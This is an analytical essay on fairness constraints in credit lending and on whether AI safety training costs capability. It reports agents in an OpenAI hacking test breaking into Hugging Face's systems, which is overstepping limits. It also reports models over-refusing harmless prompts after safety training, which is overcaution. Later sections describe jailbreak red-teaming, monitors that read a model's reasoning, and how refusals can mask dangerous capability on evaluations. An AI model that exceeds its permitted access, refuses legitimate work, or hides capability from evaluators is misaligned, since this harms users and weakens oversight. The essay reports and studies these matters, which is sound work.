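A lender must also give rejected applicants specific reasons under ECOA, and Regulation B requires these to be the main factors the lender actually considered. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders that they couldn't excuse a vague answer by pointing to the complexity of their model.

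A traditional scorecard makes a refusal fairly easy to explain. It gives applicants points for each item in their credit files, so the lender can list the items on which someone lost the most points. In a complex model, the effect of one item may depend on all the others. Suppose a model puts a typical applicant's chance of default at 5%, and the lender rejects anyone above 10%. High card balances alone raise the chance to 7%, and so does a short credit history, but an applicant with both has a 17% chance. The lender rejects her because of the combination, and there is no obvious way to divide the increase in risk between the two.

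Explanation tools can divide the 12 extra points between the two factors. SHAP, one of the best known, uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each, though it has to approximate this when there are many variables. Whether the card balances or the short history comes first, the first factor adds 2 points and the second adds 10. Each factor therefore gets 6 of the 12 points, and the lender can list both as reasons.

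Such a tool makes a complex model easier to defend, because the lender can describe to an examiner how it produces its reasons. But the applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision. If she paid off her cards, her estimated chance of default would fall 10 points, from 17% to 7%, and she would get the loan, yet the notice would be based on the tool's figure of 6 points. The tool's figures also depend on whom it treats as typical, so two honest lenders with the same model could give different reasons. A cautious lender might therefore prefer a less accurate model whose reasons can't be disputed.

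### When a ban on complex models is wasteful

Regulators could avoid these difficulties by allowing only models simple enough to understand in full. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out when that would be a mistake. In their theory, a lender builds a model and a regulator with somewhat different goals oversees it. The regulator can't take in the whole model, but can see a summary that describes its predictions in terms of a few variables. The regulator has two options:

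- **Simple models only.** The lender may use nothing but a formula based on those few variables, which the regulator controls completely.
- **Complex models with a constrained summary.** The lender may use any model whose summary matches one that the regulator chooses.

Under the second option, the regulator decides how the model treats the variables in the summary, and the lender decides everything else. Whatever the summary misses about their disagreement goes uncorrected. Under the first option, the regulator loses whatever a simple formula can't capture about the ideal model. Write *f* for the model the lender would choose if left alone and *p* for the regulator's ideal. The regulator should allow complex models when

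the part of (*f* − *p*) that a summary misses < the part of *p* that a simple formula misses,

with both parts measured by their average squared size. In words, complex models are better when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal model.

Suppose the ideal model uses 500 variables that each matter a little, and the two sides disagree only about how much weight to give old missed payments. A summary that includes missed payments will resolve the disagreement, so banning complex models would reduce accuracy without any benefit. The ban makes sense if the ideal model needs only five variables and the lender's model differs from it in hundreds of small ways.

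#### Choosing what to explain

The regulator also has to decide which variables go into the summary. Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator does better with the variables that best explain the disagreement than with those that best explain the model's predictions, which many explanation tools look for. If the disagreement is about gaps between groups, the variables that best explain it are the ones that best predict which group a person belongs to.

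The two kinds of explanation therefore serve different people. A rejected applicant needs to know what lowered her score, while a fair lending examiner needs to know what separates the groups. One report from one tool is unlikely to meet both needs well.

The economists tested the theory on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables and the simple ones used five. Each lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The table shows how much more often each model approved white applicants than minority applicants, and its average squared prediction error.

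| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, summary of what drives the predictions | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, summary of what separates the groups | About 0 | 0.1031 |

Both constrained complex models have smaller gaps and smaller errors than either simple one, so in this example a ban on complex models would have left both the lender and the regulator worse off. The regulator's constraint works by changing how much certain variables count. With the more general summary, for instance, a history of late payments adds a little over half as much to a borrower's predicted risk as it would in the lender's own model.

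The last model in the table, however, has about 10% more error than the unconstrained one, so the constraint loses 57% of the accuracy that the lender gained by moving from a simple model to a complex one. A lender that won't give up 1% would be unlikely to adopt this constraint voluntarily. Minority applicants' predicted chance of repaying is also about 4 points lower on average, so the gap in approvals might reopen at a different cutoff.

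A second test involved a regulator who worries about recessions. The constrained complex models again predicted better than the simple ones in a simulated recession, but the lender's preferred simple model did better than the constrained models in good times.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, which no real examiner can expect. But it suits the way banks already work in one respect, because only the regulator needs information about race to choose the variables, and the people building the model could meet the constraint without ever seeing that information.

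### What missing tests cost a student lender

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company. According to the National Law Review, the state alleged that the company had never tested its models for disparate impact. The models used the default rate among former students of each applicant's college, which allegedly led to worse results for some racial groups. The company's refusal notices allegedly gave inaccurate reasons because of limitations in its systems. Its staff could also overrule the model without a written policy, so similar applicants might get different decisions.

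The payment alone would not persuade every lender to test. For the hypothetical lender that spends $1 million a year on its constraint, a $2.5 million penalty would justify the expense only if the chance of incurring it were at least 40% a year. The other terms probably matter more. The penalized company must now test its models every year, stop using certain variables, set up AI governance procedures and report to the attorney general, so it will pay for the constraint anyway and have less say over its form.

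Upstart also used information about colleges. It tested its model, adjusted the college data, let an independent monitor examine the results, and kept using the data. The Massachusetts company did no tests, according to the state, and lost the use of some of its inputs. This comparison is about as close as lending comes to a direct example of assurance preserving a lender's permission to use data, but it covers only two companies, with different products and overseers, and the Massachusetts allegations never went to trial.

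### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The federal government has since removed much of this constraint. The CFPB's rule that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that disparate treatment is still illegal, as is deliberately using a neutral variable as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. It also warns that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. It doesn't list the duty to give reasons for a refusal among the changes.

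The rule offers a rough test of what fairness work is for, because different views of it lead to different predictions.

| View of fairness work | What lenders should do after the rule |
|---|---|
| It is purely a cost | Stop wherever they legally can, and use data and models they had avoided |
| It makes models better at their job | Carry on as before, whatever the law |
| It buys permission | Keep testing where another gatekeeper still wants assurance, and cut back where none does |

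The interviews count against the second view, at least as a description of what lenders believe. One bank's lawyer told Black and colleagues that the bank would skip its fair lending review if there were no legal risk. The other two views are harder to tell apart, since both predict that a lender with no gatekeeper left will stop. They differ on how many gatekeepers remain and whether lenders gain anything from satisfying them beyond avoiding penalties.

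#### What lenders have done

No lender seems to have announced that it has stopped testing or started using data it once avoided. That doesn't prove much, because lenders rarely publish their tests, examinations are confidential, and four months is a short time to rebuild a credit model.

July is also an unreliable starting point, because lenders may have started cutting back earlier if examinations drive the work. Before changing the rule, the CFPB told its staff not to assess bias on statistical evidence alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had also removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations by then.

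A national lender also has a reason to continue. Suppose it earns $20 million a year, a fairer model would reduce that by 1%, and 30% of its business is in states that still enforce disparate impact law. Using its old model everywhere else would save $140,000 a year. If building and maintaining a second model costs more than that, the lender will use the fairer one across the country. The strictest states can therefore set the national standard when the fairer model is only slightly less accurate, but they are less likely to when it is much less accurate.

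#### What courts have done

On 29 October the National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court to overturn parts of the rule (Rouzer). This is the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Neither seems to have led to a ruling yet.

The plaintiffs have a serious case on disparate impact. According to Kumar and colleagues, federal courts have consistently allowed such claims under ECOA since the 1980s. The Supreme Court has approved them under the Fair Housing Act but has never decided whether ECOA allows them. ECOA protects lenders who rely in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This protection doesn't cover claims under state law or the Fair Housing Act.

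#### What states have done

Several states have moved in the other direction. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey had adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it.

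That lawsuit is evidence of how lenders see these duties. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's complaint that every member lending in the state must now pay to check its underwriting, pricing and servicing for uneven results. The association calls these costs ongoing and unrecoverable, so it evidently doesn't think the tests pay for themselves.

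The permission argument can explain this. Mortgage lenders could already do business in New Jersey, so the rule gives them no new permission, much as the FAA's 2007 rule gave none to airlines with four-engine aircraft. The assurance available to lenders may also be weak. According to the association, a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and needn't show that a gap is large. The lender must then prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. If that is accurate, even a lender with an adverse impact ratio of 0.95 couldn't be sure it was safe.

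#### What the federal rule took away

The CFPB's rule removed some permissions along with the constraint. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit programme. Upstart had suggested this kind of programme to resolve its impasse with its monitor over accuracy. The bureau has also withdrawn its 2020 advice on designing these programmes, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports. A bank that wants to lend more to groups with poor access to credit may now have fewer ways to do so.

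The search for fairer models could become riskier too. Under the new commentary, a lender can break the law by using a neutral variable as a proxy to intentionally *advantage* a protected group. A bank that chooses between two similar models based on which approves more Black applicants might worry about that wording. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices like this, which it says federal law forbids. Lenders used to face legal risk for doing either too little or too much to help protected groups, but outside mortgages the federal risk now comes mostly from doing too much.

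Europe can't provide a comparison yet. The EU's AI Act classes most systems that score people's credit as high-risk, with duties that include risk management, documentation and human oversight, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027.

The American rule is likely to have its largest effects on credit cards and personal loans, where they will be hardest to measure because lenders don't publish applicants' race or the outcome of each application. Federal law requires many mortgage lenders to report both, so researchers will be able to check whether approval gaps in home loans change. But the effect on home loans is likely to be smaller, because the Fair Housing Act still covers them.

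## Whether safety training makes AI models more or less capable

A fairness requirement usually reduces a lender's accuracy. Language models may be different, because safety training might also make them more capable. If so, *t* in the break-even formula would be negative, and a developer could benefit from the training without gaining any new permission.

### The 2024 essay

*The case for a negative alignment tax* applies the term "negative alignment tax" only to AI systems that are more capable because of their alignment properties. This excludes gains that come from a system being allowed to do more. The essay gives three groups of examples.

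The main safety training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to the essay, RLHF makes models both less toxic and much better at tasks and conversation. It describes GPT-4 as far more useful and far more aligned than GPT-4-base, the version without this training.

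Another group rewards a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. The essay cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that did four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But OpenAI does not say in its public documentation whether it trained o1 this way.

The last group, "prosocial" designs, is conjecture. In these designs, a system's own goals would include the welfare of others. The essay suggests that such a system would be both safer and better at working with people.

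The leading labs all use RLHF, and the essay argues that this is probably because they couldn't compete without it, rather than because they fear a catastrophe. In the best case it imagines, a technique would remove the risk of human extinction and also improve models so much that anyone building advanced AI would have to use it. The essay doesn't claim that such a technique exists, and it warns that people may pass off ordinary capability work as safety work.

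### How training from human feedback works

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. If someone asks it for a story about a frog, it may produce more requests for stories. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models also reproduce the misinformation and toxicity in their training data.

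Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. **Demonstrations.** OpenAI collected about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by people, and trained the model to imitate the answers. Developers now often use millions of examples, some of them written by other models.
2. **Comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, people ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Nine answers give 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer in each pair people preferred.
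3. **Reinforcement.** The main model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the main model to raise its scores.

The reward model is only an imitation of human judgment, so a model trained too hard on its scores can end up producing strange answers that happen to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In its final version, training maximised

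reward − *β* × drift + *γ* × fit to ordinary text.

The last term is OpenAI's fix for a problem that it found when it tested the first versions on standard benchmarks.

### The first measurements

In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. But when trained without the last term, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. The table shows how the largest models (175 billion parameters) scored when the prompt included worked examples.

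| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in some of the text from GPT-3's original training recovered most of what the model had lost, but it helped much less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. The fix also doubled the training time, though training the largest InstructGPT model still took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed.

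InstructGPT is weak evidence about safety, though, because OpenAI was mostly training it to be helpful. When users asked for offensive text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because it had become better at following instructions.

Anthropic also trained for harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. In one, people asked models for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, people tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer, so that training could steer the model away from such answers.

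After this training, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Larger models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better when the prompt had no worked examples and about as well as before when it had some. Bai and colleagues called this improvement an alignment bonus. The result was consistent with an earlier paper from the same company, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which found that milder interventions didn't harm large models.

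The bonus may be less impressive than it sounds, because RLHF added nothing on average once the base model had worked examples to show it what the task was. This suggests that RLHF mostly made the model's existing abilities easier to use rather than making it more capable. That still helps users, who rarely want to write worked examples. Bai and colleagues also caution that they collected the human comparisons using their 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage.

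An earlier version of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which greatly limited its usefulness. Bai and colleagues thought they had trained it too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model can score well on harmlessness by declining to answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. This failure did not imply that the model knew less, since it could still have been able to answer. The benchmarks in the table would have missed the problem because they contain no sensitive questions.

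### Larger losses in reasoning models

The tax has reappeared in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two kinds of response, one with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal, and the other with a long chain of reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests.

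| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The long responses lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time. Huang and colleagues found the same drop in accuracy in two other reasoning models. In one of them, LIMO, the long responses lowered accuracy on a science test by 8 points without making the model any safer.

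The second row of the table is also evidence against the idea that capability and safety go together, since reasoning training more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, which did well on reasoning benchmarks but significantly worse on safety tests.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training. But they used only safety data for the safety training. OpenAI had found in 2022 that training on one kind of data damages other skills, and that mixing in the original kind of data repairs much of the damage. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer takes no precautions against such damage.

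It also doesn't show why the scores fell. A model trained on 1,000 short refusals might have lost the ability to do the mathematics, begun to answer after too little reasoning, or refused some of the questions. Each of these would lower the score, but they would need different remedies.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the damage safety training does to reasoning comes from the style of the safety data, which developers usually take from another model. They therefore had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. On a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, ordinary safety training cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the dataset. With the rewritten examples, accuracy was between 42.3% and 48.7%,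 and the model was almost as safe. A large part of the loss in this experiment therefore came from the data rather than from safety itself, though at least 9 points remained.

### Methods that nearly remove the loss

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to removing the loss of capability from safety training. They trained models on safety, mathematics, coding and general questions together, and adjusted each training step to protect reasoning.

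Each step moves the model's parameters in some direction. Call the direction that improves safety *s* and the one that improves reasoning *r*. If they conflict, meaning that *s*·*r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*,

which removes the part of the safety step that points against reasoning. Suppose *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−3, 4). Taken as it stands, the safety step would move the model 3 units the wrong way for reasoning. The formula turns it into (0, 4), which leaves reasoning alone and keeps most of the safety improvement. The protection is only approximate, because the directions change as the model moves, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

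Sun and colleagues applied the method to several versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. General ability in the table is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The last column shows how often each version responded safely to WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | General ability, before and after | Safe responses, before and after |
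|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9, 47.4 | 56.0%, 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5, 64.8 | 53.2%, 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.4, 73.8 | 56.0%, 100% |

The 14-billion-parameter model's gain is too small to mean much. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, and one extra correct answer on it accounts for the whole gain. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored slightly lower on a broad knowledge test after the training, falling from 86.6 to 85.3. It appears that general ability stayed about the same while safety improved greatly.

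Safety training did, however, make the model refuse more harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The original model refused 4.7% of them, and the safety-trained model refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training data brought this down to 22.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table appears, from its safety scores, to be the version that refused 47.7%. So a model can keep almost all its measured ability and still refuse many legitimate questions.

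These prompts are deliberately tricky, so refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's requests are harmless but look risky. A model that refuses 22% of those requests would refuse about 0.4% of all requests. If a company's customers are security researchers, 50% of their requests might be harmless but look risky, and the same model would refuse 11% of all their requests.

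Developers can also start safety training earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They tested the models on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. Scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points on average. This is encouraging because the scenarios test more than refusal, though choosing the right option in a quiz is much easier than behaving well in a long and complicated task.

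Other results suggest that the loss depends on both the model and the test. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), a stronger alignment setting lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5. The same setting lowered a Llama model's score by only about 2 points, and both models did better on a test of truthfulness. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) also got strong safety results from only 1,000 examples by changing how the models structure their reasoning.

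*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of capability that "inevitably" follows from safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must fall. The second approach fits the evidence better, because careless safety training can halve a model's reasoning scores while careful training can leave them nearly unchanged. Refusals need to be tested separately from reasoning.

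These recent figures come from models that are small or old by current standards. Anthropic's early results suggest that larger models lose less capability, but the reasoning experiments don't show whether this still holds for the strongest models.

### What counts as capability

The essay's critics in the LessWrong comments mostly accept that RLHF made models more useful, but they dispute whether this amounts to a negative tax.

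One objection is that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing here. A model that ignores instructions is neither, so training it to follow them improves both scores. The critic's example of a real trade-off is an unaligned model that sometimes writes brilliant code with a hidden back door, compared with an aligned model that reliably writes mediocre code without one. GPT-4-base was just hard to use and did not produce brilliant but sabotaged code.

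The essay's reply to another reader gives a partial answer. It points out that without RLHF or something like it, the leading models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Refusing to do so is a safety improvement that isn't just a matter of following instructions.

But helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when researchers train reward models on each separately. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and those trained only on harmlessness did just as badly at picking the more helpful one. The anthrax refusal and the usefulness of RLHF therefore seem to come largely from different parts of the training data.

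Another critic argues that a safety measure can have a small drawback even when the technique behind it also improves capability. Suppose a developer has an AI agent think through the consequences of each action before taking it. The agent will make fewer mistakes, and the developer can also have it consider whether the action is ethical, but the ethical check takes a little extra time. The critic thinks the safety part of RLHF has a similar drawback, and expects that a developer who told people to reward only helpfulness would get a more capable model.

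In reply, the essay distinguishes techniques that a developer could use for either safety or capability from techniques that inherently improve both. It puts RLHF in the second group, on the grounds that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-base, which goes far beyond refusals.

The critic has the stronger argument. RLHF explains much of the difference, but a developer can use it without the harmlessness data, as Anthropic did when it trained helpful-only models for comparison. Bai and colleagues found those models far easier to provoke into bad behaviour. A developer indifferent to safety would have to adopt RLHF to compete, but would not have to include the harmlessness data that trains models to refuse.

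However, the safety part of training may reduce a model's capability only slightly. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training their reward models, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model but only 1.5% in their largest. A developer might accept a loss that small for its reputation alone.

As with lenders' models, a safety requirement can't improve on the best model a developer could already find. But safety research can lead to new techniques that make models more capable. Once those techniques are public, other developers can adopt the parts that improve capability and omit the rest.

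A third critic argues that spending on alignment is still a tax, even if it improves the model, when the lab could have improved the model more cheaply in some other way. The essay's reply is that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest improvement available. They probably were in 2022, because RLHF cost little and let a small InstructGPT model beat a much larger GPT-3. But every leading lab now uses RLHF, so today's relevant comparison is between further safety training and other ways to spend the same money.

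The critics also look further ahead. One argues that a system with goals of its own will always pursue them less effectively if it has to serve someone else's goals too. Judd Rosenblatt, the chief executive of the company AE Studio, replied that this is why a system's own goals should include other people's, as in the prosocial designs. That would remove the conflict if anyone knew how to do it, but nobody has yet measured what such a design would cost. (Another commenter separates three meanings of the tax, only one of which concerns how capable the model is.)

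### What the losses mean for a developer

These measurements give rough values for *t*. If a model's value to its developer is proportional to its benchmark scores, the long reasoned responses in Huang and colleagues' experiment reduce the value of each use by about 11%. The developer would need about 13% more uses to break even, before counting fixed costs. With the short refusals, it would need almost twice as many uses in total. With Sun and colleagues' method, the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model would need only about 1% more uses, plus enough to replace the harmless requests the model refuses.

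A developer who trains a model carefully can therefore fairly easily satisfy the third premise of the permission argument, that a constraint takes away less value than the added uses provide. Other safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers, have their own drawbacks.

But none of these experiments included anyone who decides what a model is permitted to do. Nobody was withholding permission from s1.1-32B or granted it more when its rate of harmful answers fell to 0.8%. Bai and colleagues thought that aligned models would probably be more "deployable" than raw ones, but they didn't test this guess about permission. Finding out whether safer models get wider use requires looking at who decides on their release and what evidence those people accept.

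The essay's argument also applies to different safety measures than the permission argument does. If a measure makes a model more capable, developers will adopt it without a gatekeeper demanding it. Permission matters for measures developers would rather skip, such as training a model to refuse requests that customers would pay to have answered.

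## Which safeguards decide whether advanced AI is released

Safety training expands a model's permitted uses only if someone was refusing those uses on safety grounds. With advanced AI, the company that built the model is usually the first to refuse. No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so for most models the strictest requirements for release are rules the developer wrote for itself. Other organizations control narrower parts of what a model is permitted to do.

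| Gatekeeper | What it wants to know | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whether the model has dangerous abilities, and whether the safeguards hold | Every use of a model it hasn't released |
| Business customers | Whether the model will do their work without leaking data or causing damage | Their own use |
| Insurers | How often the system fails and what a failure costs | Insurance, though not the use itself |
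| Sector regulators | Whether a use meets the rules of a licensed trade, such as medicine | Uses within that trade |
| The US government | Varies by agency | Its own purchases, but not general release |

Customers have leverage because developers have little reason to release a model that nobody buys. Companies that give AI agents access to their systems want to know when something goes wrong. With GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI offers to alert a customer's security team to possible misbehaviour, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

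Insurers have less power. An insurer can exclude AI errors from a hospital's policy, and the hospital may then decide against the system, but a hospital willing to carry the risk can still use it. Insurers also need loss records to set a price, and a new system has none.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and research that improves AI itself. In biology, a High model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and a Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat.

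OpenAI can't safely test whether a novice would succeed, so it gives the model exams on related skills and compares the scores with those of experts. One exam has 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%. It passed the threshold on three of the four exams for the High level and on none of the four for the Critical level, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology.

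A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities even if it is just as capable. On a test of laboratory know-how with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers, which was 90%. Without this adjustment, a developer could keep a model's score below a threshold by training it to refuse, even though anyone who got around that training could still use the capability.

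For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two definitions of Critical, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

- It can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. In tests by Irregular, an outside laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, however. The evidence left some room for judgment, and OpenAI chose the stricter rating.

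Once a model crosses a threshold, it can be released only with safeguards, so *N*₀ in the break-even formula falls to zero. OpenAI staff write a report on the safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

The people who judge the assurance for an advanced AI system are employed by the company that gains from its release, whereas a bank's memo about a disputed model goes to an examiner who has no share in the profits. They can also change the rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

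### How OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Separately, it had paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

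Astra came with several layers of protection:

- OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Filters check what users ask and what the model answers. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which can block the answer.
- A separate monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop most tasks partway through.
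- Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more, and OpenAI can suspend or ban them.
- At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with other approved defenders to follow.

OpenAI also gave four outside firms unusual access to the safeguards and asked them to break through. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the successor model has the same Critical rating (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

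The first two premises of the permission argument seem to hold in this case. OpenAI was withholding its own permission because it lacked assurance, and the safeguards gave it enough assurance to go ahead. They also led OpenAI to allow a much wider release than it otherwise would have, since its own framework would have kept Astra off the market without them.

### Why Anthropic paused its releases

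By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two separate delays on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

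This pause is a fairly pure example of a missing safeguard blocking a release. The models exist, customers would pay for them, and no regulator ordered Anthropic to wait. Better filters would presumably allow the release, though only Anthropic can say when they are good enough. The company did something similar when it kept its Mythos model from general release for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

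Delaying a release is expensive, and work on safeguards takes staff away from making the next model more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Amodei thinks other gatekeepers, such as job candidates and customers, make up for some of what a developer loses by adopting responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes candidates who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Researchers are scarce and can refuse to work for a developer they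 distrust, but Amodei is a chief executive describing his own strategy, and he doesn't measure the effect.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, possibly because investors approved of the delay. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and we can't tell from one morning's trading why they rose. Investors may have been more excited by rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, or they may have liked Amodei's call for laws that would slow down his competitors.

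On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model this way, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Two weeks offers very little assurance to someone who wants a ban, however much the wait burdens the company.

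### What misuse filters cost

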